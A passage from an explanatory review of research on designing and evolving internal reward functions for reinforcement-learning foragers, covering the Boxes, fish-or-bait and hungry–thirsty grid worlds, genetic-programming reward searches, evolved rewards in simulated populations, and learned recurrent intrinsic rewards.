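With a food-only reward, the forager gets no reward until it happens to open a box and then eat on the next step. A reward for opening comes one step earlier, whether or not the forager then eats. It is also useful in all six layouts, because every forager must open boxes to eat. Each forager still has to learn the route to the boxes, which differs between layouts.

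The advantage is easier to see in the step condition. During the foodless half, the food-only forager loses 0.01 at every step whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer the boxes. The forager with the best reward uses that time to learn where the boxes are and how to open them. In the 2009 plots, it eats at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appears, while the food-only forager starts slowly and speeds up as it learns.

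The search scored whole lives, so it could build into the reward the fact that boxes would later hold food, which may make the comparison seem unfair. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the reward carries prior knowledge. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise against this in their textbook, arguing that a reward should specify what a robot should achieve, not how. Singh and colleagues accept this advice for designers who write rewards by hand, but point out that their own rewards came from an extensive search.

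The best rewards are also higher for a meal eaten while both boxes are open, which is likely only if the forager has recently visited the other box. Foragers with these rewards run back and forth between the boxes, while foragers rewarded only for food mostly wait beside one until it closes. A waiting forager eats about every 12 steps, because the box takes about ten steps to close, and opening it and eating take one step each. If the boxes are five moves apart, a forager running between them eats about every 10 steps, ignoring failed moves. The researchers chose the closing probability to make running better than waiting in most layouts.

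A forager that waited beside one box from its first step would eat more than 800 times in 10,000 steps. The published plots go up to only 600, so even the best foragers spent much of their lives learning and exploring at random.

Some rewards kept both boxes open more of the time than the best reward did, but the forager ate less. Eating takes a step that the forager could use to start towards the next box, so if the reward for opening is too high compared with the reward for eating, the forager leaves the food behind. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a similar confusion in systems that infer human goals from behaviour. Someone may eat vegetables only for their health and dislike the taste, but common methods of learning rewards do not distinguish eating for health from eating for taste. The Boxes search could safely reward opening boxes as a means to eating because it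 scored every candidate reward by meals eaten.

### The control for an optimistic start

Part of the gain in worlds like this comes from an optimistic start, which is a simpler cause than the boxes. The forager's Q-values start within 0.001 of zero. If hunger brings a small negative reward at each step, actions the forager has tried without finding food soon have negative values, while untried actions stay near zero. The forager therefore prefers actions it has not tried. The start is called optimistic because the initial values are higher than the rewards the forager has received so far.

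Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, show that adding a constant b to every reward is equivalent to changing the starting Q-values. The constant shifts the true value of every action by the same amount, C = b/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the same. The equivalence follows from the Q-learning update. If all the Q-values are C higher, the new estimate is

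r + b + γ (max Q + C) = r + γ max Q + C

because b + γC = C. Each update therefore keeps the difference at C and leaves the agent's choices unchanged. An agent that starts at zero with the constant behaves exactly like one that starts at −C without it. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.005 per step has the same effect as starting every Q-value at 0.5.

Singh and colleagues therefore added whichever hunger penalty worked best to the food-only reward. This control did much better than the best food-only reward without a penalty, both here and in a companion world where the forager also had to drink. Comparing only with the plain food-only reward would have exaggerated the benefit of rewarding box-opening.

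The best internal reward still beat the control in both conditions, so its advantage cannot come only from a uniform push towards untried actions. A larger hunger penalty alone probably does not explain the gap either. The best reward in the step condition has a larger penalty than the control, 0.05 against 0.01, but the search could choose among penalties for the control too.

The arithmetic may also explain why the control waits beside one box. In the constant condition, a meal every 12 steps has a discounted total of about 6, while optimism adds only 0.5 to an untried action. Once the forager can eat reliably from one box, the optimistic start no longer gives it much reason to look for the other.

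The control does not rule out a more selective head start, such as higher starting values only for opening boxes, which might help in the constant condition. Singh and colleagues argue that in the step condition it would help only if its effect lasted through the 10,000 steps without food.

In a later experiment, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (*The pursuit of happiness*, 2022) gave Q-learning foragers the designer's reward minus a constant, which they call the aspiration level. In a 7 × 7 grid where reaching food moved the forager to a random square, subtracting 0.05 per step was enough to raise the average total reward over 12,500 steps from 383 to 772. They illustrate the reason with a row of four squares and food at the far end. Each foodless square acquires a negative value once visited, so the forager moves on to the next one. Without the constant, visited and unvisited squares both have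 a value of zero, and the forager wanders back and forth.

A constant that is too large does harm. In a 13 × 13 grid, the best constant was only 0.001. In a version of that grid where reaching food returned the forager to its starting area, even that constant led one forager to take a needlessly long route to the food, because the values of the starting squares had fallen so low.

Dubey and colleagues report that optimistic starting values do not fully explain the benefit of the constant. This is hard to reconcile with the equation above, which is exact for a tabular Q-learner if the constant applies at every step. A real difference in performance would require starting values that did not match the constant, or some other mismatch between the two agents.

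### Fish or bait

Sorg varied the length of the forager's life in a grid world. The grid has an endless supply of worms in the top-right corner and of fish in the bottom-right. At the worm square, the forager can eat a worm or pick one up as bait. It can eat a fish only if it is carrying a worm, and if it uses the eat action on the way to the fish, it eats the bait. The designer reward is 0.04 for a worm and 1.0 for a fish. The forager observes its location, whether it is carrying a worm, and its hunger level, which shows whether it has just eaten a fish, a worm or nothing.

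A forager that stays on the worm square can earn 0.04 per step. A fishing trip takes at least 12 steps, including picking up the bait, eating the fish and moving five squares each way, so it earns at most 0.083 per step. A forager that has mastered fishing can therefore earn about twice as much as one that eats bait. But eating bait is much easier to learn, because the forager only has to find one square and stay there.

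Sorg searched for the best reward separately at 50 lifetime lengths, from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. Each candidate reward gave one number to each of the three hunger levels, and with 39 possible values per level there were 59,319 candidates. As a control similar to the one in Boxes, Sorg also found the best version of the designer reward with a constant added. The results are averages over 200 runs.

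The best internal reward outperformed the control at every lifetime length, but only slightly for lifetimes up to 25,000 steps. Some of that small lead could be luck if the winners were selected and scored on the same runs, because the best internal reward was chosen from a much larger set than the control was.

Under the best reward, the forager gets almost all its designer reward from bait when it has 25,000 steps or fewer, and from fish when it has 26,000 or more. With the reward chosen for 26,000 steps, it takes about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, which leaves about 14,000 in which to catch up with a bait-eater. If the bait-eater starts earning almost at once and the two totals are equal at 26,000 steps, fishing must earn about 26/14, or 1.9, times as much per step.

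With the control reward, the switch to fish comes only at a lifetime of 40,000 steps. By the same ratio, fishing breaks even over that lifetime if learning to fish takes about 18,500 steps. A well-chosen reward therefore seems to save the forager about 6,500 steps of learning.

From 40,000 steps onwards, the forager with the best reward stays about 450 units of designer reward, or 450 fish, ahead of the control forager. This suggests that both eventually fish at the same rate and that the control forager just starts later. Its deficit therefore shrinks as a share of the total, unlike the food-only forager's deficit in the hidden-worm world.

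### How lifetime and exploration change the best reward

The forager has no information about how long it will live, and its Q-learning rule is the same whether it has 1,000 steps left or 50,000, so the search has to choose a reward that suits the lifetime. Sorg points out that one can treat the lifetime as part of the designer's goal or as a fact about the world, in which food stops being available at a certain time. Either way, the lifetime is not a property of the learning program.

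The best reward also depends on how the forager learns, much as it depended on planning depth in the visible-worm world. In Sorg's main experiment, one action in ten was random (ε = 0.1). With a higher ε, the switch from bait to fish came at longer lifetimes. With six actions available, a forager carrying bait eats it by accident about once in 60 steps when ε is 0.1, and once in 12 when ε is 0.5. Frequent accidents make fishing harder to learn, so the forager needs a longer life to benefit from learning it.

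The designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm, but the best internal reward for shorter lifetimes favors worms. For lifetimes up to about 12,000 steps, it gives a small reward for worms and none for fish, because the forager would not learn to fish in time. Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it gives a large reward for worms and a large penalty for eating fish. The forager could learn to fish in that time but would not have long enough left to benefit, and the penalty keeps it from trying.

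From 26,000 steps, the best reward gives a high reward for fish and a heavy punishment for eating worms, so that the forager does not eat its bait. The punishment works only if it makes eating a worm worse than eating nothing, although the designer prefers a worm to nothing. The large gains at long lifetimes therefore also come from a reward whose ranking of outcomes differs from the designer's. The control adds the same constant to every outcome, so it cannot change their order. At around 40,000 steps, however, its constant is negative enough to make the reward for a worm slightly negative, which discourages worm-eating early in life while the Q-values are still near zero.

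A reward that is best for one lifetime can be a poor choice for another. If a designer used the reward found for 25,000 steps in a life of 50,000, the forager would keep eating bait and avoiding fish. By the estimates above, it would earn about 30% less than a forager that spent its first 12,000 steps learning to fish.

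## Genetic programming searches for foraging rewards

The exhaustive searches in the Boxes and fishing worlds could compare only rewards from a fixed list, each of which assigned one number to every combination of a few facts. Genetic programming instead creates small computer programs that each calculate a reward for the forager, then keeps and varies those that score best, so it needs no list. Researchers first tried this in the companion to the Boxes world, where the forager also has to drink.

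### The hungry–thirsty world

Singh and colleagues built the hungry–thirsty world in 2009 on the same 6 × 6 grid as the Boxes world, with the same kind of Q-learning forager. One corner has food and another has water. Each forager gets one of the 12 possible arrangements at random and keeps it for a life of 75,000 steps. It can move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating relieves its hunger for one step, and the designer reward counts the steps on which it is not hungry. Drinking earns no designer reward, but the forager cannot eat while it is thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasts ten steps on average.

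Neighbouring corners are at least five moves apart, so a forager that drinks and walks straight to the food has at most a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of arriving before it is thirsty again. In the four arrangements that put food and water at opposite corners, the walk takes at least ten moves and the chance is at most 35%. A forager that arrives in time can eat until thirst returns, and then it has to go back for water.

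The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each with one number for every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Just eaten | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The difference in the top row matters most because the forager is hungry most of the time. Thirst lowers the reward by an extra 0.04 per step, although the designer does not care about thirst. The reward is higher for a meal that leaves the forager thirsty, but this probably matters little because thirst returns after only about one meal in ten.

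With a food-only reward, drinking gains value only after the forager has drunk, crossed the grid in time and eaten. A forager still wandering at random rarely does this, and when it does, the value spreads back towards the water one step at a time. With the thirst penalty, drinking raises the reward by 0.04 per step, starting on the next step and continuing for as long as the drink lasts. The discounted total is 0.04/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 0.37. Once the forager has learned to drink, it is able to eat for more of its life, so it is also more likely to discover the food.

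Too strong a thirst penalty reduces how much the forager eats, because the forager can avoid almost all thirst by staying at the water and drinking. Under some rewards, it was free of thirst for much longer than under the best reward, but it ate less. Every reward that beat the best food-only reward included some thirst penalty, and the amount eaten peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. A person writing the reward by hand could easily miss this narrow useful range. Booth, Knox and colleagues later studied hand-written rewards for this world in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*.

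The level of the reward also matters. Under the best reward, a forager that stays at the water without eating still loses 0.01 per step, for a discounted total of −1. The optimistic start that helped foragers in the Boxes world therefore keeps it exploring here too. If being hungry but not thirsty earned a small positive reward instead, the forager could have no reason to leave the water.

As in the Boxes world, the reward contains only what is true in every arrangement, and each forager has to learn its own routes. Singh and colleagues show one trained forager that goes back and forth between food and water. It behaves mostly at random in the rooms it never needed to visit.

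### How the search breeds reward programs

Spector (2001), in *Automatic Programming of Agents by Genetic Programming*, sets out the method as a loop, which John Koza described in 1992. Applied to foragers, it works like this:

1. Create a population of random programs. Each takes some facts about the forager's situation as inputs and produces a number, the reward.
2. Score every program as in the earlier searches, by the average amount of food that new foragers eat when they live with it as their internal reward in several sampled worlds.
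3. Make the next generation by copying high-scoring programs with random changes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until some stopping condition holds, then take the best program.

The next generation inherits only the reward program, not the Q-values a forager has learned, so the search can favour only rewards that help a forager learn from scratch.

The hungry–thirsty searches used PushGP, which breeds programs in a language called Push. Spector, in *Genetic Programming with Push*, describes it as a language designed for programs that evolve. Its instructions take their inputs from stacks, one for each type of data, and put their results back. A stack is a pile of values on which the last value added is the first one out. Suppose "thirsty" and "hungry" are each 1 when true and 0 when false, and a program reads:

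thirsty, −0.04, multiply, hungry, −0.51, multiply, add, 0.5, add

For a hungry and thirsty forager, the first two items put 1 and −0.04 on the stack, and "multiply" replaces them with −0.04. The next three items add −0.51 to the pile. "Add" combines the two numbers into −0.55, and the last two items bring the total to −0.05, which is the reward. If the forager is hungry but not thirsty, the same program gives −0.01, and if it has just eaten and is not thirsty, it gives 0.5. So nine items are enough to reproduce three of the four numbers in the best reward of 2009. (The fourth comes out as 0.46 instead of 1.0.)

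The usual random changes are mutation, which alters part of one program, and crossover, which combines parts of two. Mutation might strengthen the thirst penalty by changing −0.04 to −0.06, or disrupt the calculation by deleting "thirsty". Push skips an instruction if the stack holds too few values for it, so even a badly damaged program runs and gets a score. The language-model searches described earlier, in which a model writes candidate rewards as code, follow a similar cycle, but the model can use knowledge about the task to propose changes.

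### What the evolved rewards added

The first of these studies, Niekum's *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), compared evolved rewards with the best reward from the 2009 exhaustive search. When the programs had the same two inputs as that search, hunger and thirst, the best evolved reward led to more eating than the 2009 reward. Niekum's explanation is that the evolved reward could use any numbers, while the exhaustive search had to choose from a coarse set.

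The two-input result is a weak test of genetic programming because any program with two yes-or-no inputs amounts to four numbers, one for each combination of inputs. Being able to search through elaborate programs therefore didn't help, and any standard numerical method for tuning four numbers might have done as well.

The second search was harder because the programs could also use the forager's row and column. This gave 144 combinations of inputs, so an exhaustive search that tried only two values for each would have to test about 2 × 10⁴³ rewards. The evolutionary search lagged behind the two-input search until about the tenth generation, then moved ahead and found a slightly better reward.

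One possible reason location helps is that food and water are always in corners, so a reward could encourage a new forager to try the 4 corner squares before the other 32. The reward cannot indicate which corner has the food, because the food is equally likely to be in any of them and the same reward must work across all arrangements. Niekum does not print the winning programs, so this explanation of how they used location is only a guess.

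Niekum then added two irrelevant inputs in one search and four in another, each a random whole number from 0 to 4. Four such inputs multiply the number of input combinations by 625, yet the search slowed only a little. A program that adds one of these numbers to the reward does not change which behaviour is best on average, but it makes the reward noisier, so its forager learns more slowly and the program tends to score worse.

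Niekum concludes that the search learned to ignore the irrelevant inputs and suggests that the method may extend to larger problems. The evidence is curves of the best score found so far, which can never fall and is partly due to luck if the scores are noisy. The curves show that the irrelevant inputs barely slowed the search. To show that the winning programs ignored those inputs, one would have to inspect the programs or run them with the irrelevant inputs held constant.

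The claim that the search is efficient is also hard to check, because Niekum's two-page paper gives no population size. If each generation had 324 programs, the search would have tested as many rewards by the tenth generation as the entire exhaustive search. Evolution does have the advantage when location is an input, because exhaustive search is then impossible, but the relevant comparison would then be with other methods that can handle many numbers, such as the gradient methods of Dabney and Barto or of Sorg and colleagues.

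### Changing worlds and short lives

The fuller study, by Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, identifies three kinds of problem where searching for a reward might be especially useful. In the first, the agent could face any of a range of worlds, as in the basic hungry–thirsty test. In the second, the world changes during the agent's life, and in the third, the agent's life is short. (A short paper by Niekum, Spector and Barto in 2011 presents the main ideas again and refers to the fuller study for results.)

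The evolved rewards did better in all these tests. W. B. Langdon, who maintains a bibliography of genetic programming, notes in the entry for Niekum and colleagues that the improvement is statistically significant but seems slight when the world stays the same, and larger when it changes or when the forager's life is short.

This is the expected result if the forager could eventually learn the task from food alone. If an evolved reward saved it 5,000 steps of learning, for example, that would be 7% of a 75,000-step life but half of a 10,000-step life. When the world changes, some of the forager's old Q-values become wrong, so it has to learn again and can benefit from the better reward again. The foragers that ate fish or bait similarly had a fixed head start that mattered less the longer they lived.

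Langdon also describes the evolved program's output as an addition to the usual reward, and calls it "shaping". Nothing forces the additions to cancel out over a life, so it is not potential-based shaping. Adding the output to the food reward hardly restricts the search. A program with hunger among its inputs can cancel or outweigh the food reward, so the total can still be almost any function of the inputs. Niekum wanted this freedom, and describes the aim as finding a new problem that is easier to solve than the original and has a closely related solution.

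None of these runs tests whether a reward can make up for a missing memory. The forager observes its location, hunger and thirst, and the food and water stay where they are, so it sees the full state, as the foragers in the Boxes world do. In the changing worlds, a memory might help the forager notice a change, but the experiments do not separate that benefit from the need to relearn quickly. The thirst penalty speeds up learning, whereas the recency bonus in the hidden-worm world helps a forager that would stay stuck however long it lived if it were rewarded only for food.

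### Evolved rewards for foragers with limited perception

Pedro Sequeira, Francisco Melo and Ana Paiva, of the University of Lisbon, applied genetic programming to foragers that cannot perceive everything that matters. They started with appraisal theories from psychology, which hold that emotions arise when a person or animal evaluates its situation, for instance as new or as helpful to its goals. In *Learning by Appraising* (2014), they built four reward features on such evaluations and searched for the best weights in several foraging worlds. They report that the features helped the foragers overcome some of their limitations.

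That result could not show that a search would find such features on its own, since the researchers had supplied them. Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2016), in *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore started with reward programs that combined more basic quantities, such as the number of visits to a state, the estimated value of an action, and the distance to a likely goal. The search scored each program by how much prey its forager caught, kept the highest-scoring programs, and changed the others by mutation and crossover.

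One foraging world was a version of the hungry–thirsty world. Another had a fence that took more effort to climb, up to a limit, each time the forager crossed it in one direction. In others, the value of each kind of prey changed with the seasons. The foragers learned a model of their world and planned with it, using a method that first updates the Q-values most affected by new experience.

The researchers examined the best programs and reduced them to five signals:

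| Signal | What it measures | Similar feature in the earlier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitness | The designer reward expected from this action here | Food reward |
| Value | The long-term reward expected from this action here | None |
| Advantage | How much worse this action is than the best one here | None |
| Predictability | How likely the action is to lead to a given next state | Model-error feature |
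| Novelty | How familiar the forager is with this state | Count-based bonus |

The forager can calculate all five from records that most learning agents keep anyway, so the designer needs to know nothing about the particular world. Two of them resemble the count-based bonus and the model-error feature that Sorg and colleagues had chosen by hand for the Dark Room and the Windy world. This is some evidence that the two are good ingredients for a reward, although Sequeira and colleagues knew the earlier work and chose the ingredients from which the search built its programs.

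The value signal looks circular, because it rewards the forager for its own expectation of reward. If that expectation is the forager's Q-value and the signal has weight w, then once the Q-values settle they satisfy

Q(s, a) = r + wQ(s, a) + γ × (expected best Q-value in the next state)

where r is the rest of the reward. Moving the wQ term to the left and dividing by 1 − w gives the ordinary equation again, with every reward divided by 1 − w and a discount factor of γ/(1 − w). So the signal makes the forager more or less far-sighted. With γ = 0.99, a weight of −0.1 lowers the discount factor to 0.9. A positive weight has to be less than 0.01, because at 0.01 the discount factor reaches 1 and the values can grow without limit.

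Similar algebra applies to the advantage signal, which is zero for the best action and negative for the others. With a weight w between 0 and 1, the signal leaves the best action's value unchanged and divides every other action's shortfall by 1 − w, so a weight of 0.5 doubles the gap. The forager's final ranking of its actions stays the same, but the wider gap could make that ranking less vulnerable to small errors during learning.

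Neither signal shows where a forager has just been, but the novelty signal can partly make up for this, depending on how it treats repeated visits. Suppose a forager has visited one end of a corridor 50 times and the other 49 times. Under the count-based bonus, which shrinks as 1/(n + 1) after n visits, the two ends differ by only 0.0004, too little to affect its choice. If the signal is the raw number of visits, the difference is still 1, as it was after the first visit. A penalty on raw visit counts would therefore keep sending the forager to the end it had visited less, much as the recency bonus sends the hidden-worm forager to places it has not visited recently.

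When the researchers reduced the programs to signals, they dropped any constants that the programs added to the reward, because they thought these had little effect on behaviour. That is doubtful for foragers that learn from scratch, since a constant penalty made a large difference to the Q-learning foragers in the Boxes and hungry–thirsty worlds. The foragers here learn differently, so the effect may have been smaller, but the five signals may not contain everything useful in the evolved programs.

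Sequeira and colleagues next tested the signals outside foraging, in a set of much larger worlds based on the video game Pac-Man. They reused the choice of signals but searched for new weights for each game, sampling combinations evenly instead of using genetic programming. The best combinations did better than the designer's reward alone. This is a broader test than the swap between the Dark Room and the Windy world.

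The signals are useful to a forager's designer whether or not they amount to emotions. The search had no access to appraisal theory, and the researchers compared its results with the theory afterwards. Novelty matches one of the theory's main dimensions by name, but the other matches depend on interpretation, such as whether a high Q-value is like finding something pleasant.

The experiments compare rewards for the same limited forager, so they show that a reward can make up for part of what the forager cannot perceive, but not how much of the resulting loss the reward recovers. The hidden-worm test measured this by including a belief-state agent. A similar comparison here would show how much a forager could gain by keeping track of what it cannot see.

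### Rewards that evolve through births and deaths

In all the searches so far, the researchers score each life and choose which rewards to keep. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) instead simulates natural selection, so a reward spreads only if the agents that have it survive and reproduce. Kenji Doya and Eiji Uchibe had already used evolution to search for rewards in 2008, but they added those rewards to a task reward they had fixed.

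The agents in the newer study are circles that push themselves around a walled two-dimensional space. Their distance sensors cover only the 120 degrees in front of them and detect only the nearest object in each direction, which leaves much of the world out of sight. A piece of food provides 1 unit of energy. A resting agent uses 0.001 units per step, and a moving one typically uses two or three times as much. An agent with no energy left has about a 1% chance of dying at each step. Having more energy lowers that chance, and old age raises it.

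An agent with more energy is also more likely to have a child, which appears nearby and receives 40% of its parent's energy. The child inherits two reward weights and learns from its own experience how to earn that reward:

reward = (food weight × pieces eaten) + (0.01 × movement weight × force of movement)

Each weight changes at birth. About half of these changes are smaller than 0.02, but roughly one in sixteen is larger than 0.2, so a family of agents can occasionally jump to a very different reward. The first agents have random weights, and some start with no reward for food or even a penalty for it.

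Unsurprisingly, a positive food weight evolved from these random beginnings. The earlier experiments could not show whether this would happen without researchers deciding in advance to count food. Here nobody counted it, and a reward for eating spread because the agents that had it lived longer and left more children.

The movement weight was less predictable. Moving uses energy, so Kanagawa and Doya expected evolution to produce a small penalty for moving, like a feeling of fatigue. In some cases it did, but in others it produced a large reward for moving, which can make agents so active that they forage inefficiently.

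One possible explanation is that a reward for movement works like an exploration bonus, bringing a young agent into contact with food before it has learned to look for it. Other results suggest that this is not the full explanation. The evolved rewards for movement were smaller when food was scarcer or moved to new places from time to time, though an exploration bonus ought to be more useful in those conditions. It seems more likely that wasted effort does little harm when food is plentiful and more harm when it is scarce.

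When there was too much food, the rewards stopped evolving, presumably because nearly any reward was enough for survival. Selection was also weak for foods that mattered less. In some runs, the researchers added food worth only 0.2 units or poison that took away 0.4 units, each with its own reward weight, and those weights were less stable than the weight for normal food. A search with an explicit score can, in principle, detect a small advantage by averaging over more simulated lives. An evolving population can't add lives in this way, so chance can outweigh a small difference between two rewards.

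In Bailey (2025), *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, parents pass on rewards revised in the light of their own experience, so changes to the reward depend less on lucky mutations. The simulated creatures, called Ents, live in a three-dimensional world of plants that grow using light. They eat plants, fruit processed into food, and each other. They can observe only part of the world, and every action uses energy. An Ent that cannot find food lives off its fat and then its body mass until it dies.

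An Ent's reward has several components, each with its own coefficient. The Ent inherits these coefficients from its mother, along with an expectation of how much reward each component will bring over time. When an Ent becomes a mother, it passes on coefficients and expectations that reflect its own life. Bailey calls this rule Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation.

Bailey tested the rule by changing what the population needed to do to survive. The Ents gave up a behaviour that their original reward encouraged but that had become harmful, did more of a beneficial one, and responded appropriately to new items. An agent with a fixed reward can find new ways to get what the reward favours, but the reward will still favour those things if they become harmful. A forager with the hungry–thirsty reward, for instance, would keep seeking water even if thirst no longer prevented it from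 eating.

Bailey argues that an animal in an ecosystem has no single measure of success that a designer could write down, and that a permanent goal might stop suiting the animals when their world changes. Even a natural choice, such as a reward for each surviving offspring, would come too late and too rarely to teach an animal how to find food.

The designer still has much influence in both studies. Kanagawa and Doya allowed rewards for only food and movement, and they set the energy losses that determine which agents survive. Bailey chose the components of the reward, their starting values and the rule for revising them. Without a fixed score, the optimal reward problem no longer has a defined answer, because there is no quantity for the best reward to maximise. Bailey accepts this and notes that the process may not lead to the best behaviour, as evolution often doesn't in nature. In Kanagawa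 and Doya's simulation, a reward for wasting energy could persist alongside food rewards that worked well, whereas a search that scored foragers by their energy would have selected against it.

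## Learned reward functions with memory, for agents without it

In every experiment described so far, researchers decided in advance which facts about the past a reward could use, such as the time since the agent last visited a square. Zheng, Oh and colleagues left that choice to training in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019). They trained a neural network to compute the internal reward from the agent's whole history, so that agents learning from that reward would collect more designer reward.

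### A recurrent reward and a memoryless policy

The reward network is recurrent, so it carries a set of numbers from each step to the next. Its output can therefore depend on anything that has happened in the agent's life so far. A life consists of many episodes, each a fresh attempt at the task, and the network doesn't reset these numbers between episodes.

The policy is a separate network with no recurrent part. It turns the current observation into a probability for each action, so it is memoryless in the same sense as the hidden-worm forager. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. These change after every 4 to 16 steps, depending on the world, so they can hold some information about recent events.

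The forager planned with its reward, so a drop in a bonus could change its next move. This agent's reward affects its behaviour only by changing the policy's weights, so the reward network has to retrain the agent to send it somewhere new.

### Learning within a life and across lives

Each life starts with a policy whose weights, θ, are random. In the inner loop, the policy learns from the internal reward by making actions more likely when a lot of reward follows them:

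θ ← θ + α G_η ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)

Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability of action a given observation s, and ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) is the change in the weights θ that makes that action more likely. G_η is the discounted internal reward from that step to the end of the episode, where η denotes the reward network's weights, and α is the learning rate.

The outer loop adjusts η to raise the lifetime return, which is the designer reward collected over the whole life:

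∇_η J = E[ G_life × ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) × ∇_η θ ]

The last factor, ∇_η θ, measures how a small change to the reward network would have changed the policy's current weights. The middle factor measures how a change in those weights would have affected the probability of the action the agent took. G_life is the designer reward from that step onwards. This method differentiates through the policy's learning instead of through a planner's calculation, as the earlier gradient method did.

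Suppose a policy has a single weight θ, starting at 0, and goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). The agent goes right, and the network gives it a reward of η. With α = 0.1, θ becomes 0.1 × 0.5 × η, or 0.05η. The agent later goes right again and collects 3 units of designer reward. The gradient for η is about 3 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075, so η rises, because rewarding the first move made the second more likely. If the agent had gone left the second time and collected the same 3 units, the gradient would have been about −0.075 and η would have fallen.

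A life can contain thousands of policy updates, too many to differentiate through. Zheng and colleagues therefore followed the effect of each reward through only five updates and trained a second recurrent network to estimate the designer's reward still to come. They also discounted the lifetime return by a factor of 0.99 per step, whereas in the foraging experiments every meal counted equally.

As in the earlier searches, only the designer's reward counts towards the score. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) notes that such methods usually need an outside measure like this, because training could otherwise produce a reward function that gives the maximum reward for everything.

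Training the reward network takes a lot of experience. The researchers ran 64 lives in parallel and adjusted the network 200,000 times, which in the Empty Rooms world amounts to about half a billion steps, or at least 25,000 lives.

### Hidden goals and changing values

Zheng and colleagues tested the method in four grid worlds, training a separate reward network for each.

| World | What the agent has to find out | Episodes per life | Maximum steps per episode |
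| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty Rooms | Which square in four rooms is the invisible goal | 200 | 100 |
| Random ABC | Which of three objects is worth most | 50 | 10 |
| Key-Box | That boxes need a key, and which of three boxes is worth most | 5,000 | 100 |
| Non-stationary ABC | Which object is worth most at the moment | 1,000 | 10 |

In Empty Rooms, the goal stays in the same place for a whole life and moves between lives. In Random ABC and Key-Box, each life has its own values for the objects or boxes, with A between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. In Non-stationary ABC, A and C are worth 1 and −1 and swap values every 250 episodes, while B is always worth −0.5. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or an object, opens a box, or runs out of time.

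Random ABC shows why the training target is the return over a lifetime rather than a single episode. Choosing A over C lowers the expected return of the current episode, since A is worth 0 on average and C is worth 0.25. But an agent that tries each of them once and then keeps to the better one averages 0.396 in every later episode, for a total of about 19 over 50 episodes, compared with 12.5 for always choosing C. Zheng and colleagues used this plan as their upper bound for Random ABC, although an agent could do slightly better by skipping C whenever A turns out to be worth more than 0.5.

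They compared the learned reward with the designer reward alone and with the designer reward plus a count-based bonus. They reported the results only as learning curves averaged over 30 runs, without numerical scores.

In Empty Rooms, agents with the learned reward did better than both. The reward drew them to unvisited squares until they found the goal, then encouraged them to return to it without exploring further. The count-based bonus and a curiosity bonus based on prediction errors both kept encouraging exploration after the agent had found the goal. The learned reward stopped because its training had covered thousands of lives, each with exactly one goal.

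In Random ABC, the learned reward produced nearly the best possible behaviour. In one life where A was worth 0.2 and C was worth 0.1, it favoured A in the first episode, C in the second and A again in the third. If the agent went to C first, the reward favoured A next. It discouraged visits to B throughout. The policy could not remember earlier visits, so the reward network had to compare A and C.

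In Key-Box, agents with only the designer's reward never learned to open a box, while those with the learned reward came close to the best possible exploration. The designer's reward gives nothing for collecting the key, but agents need the key in every life, so training could make the network reward collecting it. The Boxes foragers benefited similarly from a reward for opening boxes.

In Non-stationary ABC, the learned reward became negative for the agent's usual choice a few episodes before the values swapped. This made the policy less certain, so the agent recovered faster after the swap than agents with the other rewards. The recurrent network can learn to predict the swaps only because they come at regular intervals.

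The learned reward has an advantage in these comparisons because it contains knowledge from thousands of earlier lives, while the other agents start with none. The comparisons show that a reward can store such knowledge, but beating a count-based bonus does not show that a reward is the best place to store it.

### Removing the reward's memory

Zheng and colleagues also trained reward networks that received only the current step. Agents with these rewards did much worse, and the researchers concluded that access to the lifetime history was crucial. The policies had no memory in either case, so the difference came from the reward.

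This comparison is clearer than the hidden-worm test of a reward table without history, where the two rewards also differed in how much they had to learn. Here both kinds of reward were neural networks with the same training target, although the recurrent one also had an extra layer.

In a second test, the researchers used the return from a single episode as the training target instead of the lifetime return. This hurt performance in Random ABC, Key-Box and Non-stationary ABC, where an agent may have to accept a bad episode to learn something useful for later ones. In Empty Rooms, the agent gives up no reward by searching for the goal, and the researchers report no such benefit from the lifetime target.

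### Putting the memory in the policy instead

Policies that also learn across many lives are a fairer comparison. RL² trains a recurrent policy to maximise the lifetime return, so the memory is in the policy. MAML learns starting weights from which an ordinary policy can adapt to a new task in a few updates.

RL² did better than the learned reward, mainly because it performed well from the start of each life. Agents with the learned reward began by acting randomly but eventually reached about the same level as RL², and they did better than MAML. So when the agent and its actions stay the same, a trained policy with a memory is the better choice. It is unclear how much of its lead comes from the memory, because the RL² policy also starts each life able to move around the grid.

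### New actions and a different learner

The learned reward had an advantage when the agent's actions changed. Zheng and colleagues took the reward trained in Random ABC and used it to train new agents. Some had reversed controls, so that "left" moved them right and "up" moved them down, and others had four extra diagonal moves. Both kinds learned successfully, while RL² and MAML did poorly with the reversed controls. The trained policies had no outputs for the extra moves, so they could not be tested directly on the agents that had them.

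A policy stores how to reach an object, such as pressing "left" when the object is on the left. If the controls are reversed, that rule takes the agent away from the object. The reward stores which object to reach, and a new agent with random weights has to learn what its buttons do whether or not they are reversed. Zheng and colleagues explain that the reward responds to changes in the agent's state, not to its actions. For this to be true, the reward network must make little or no use of the actions, although the paper's formal definition includes them in the network's input.

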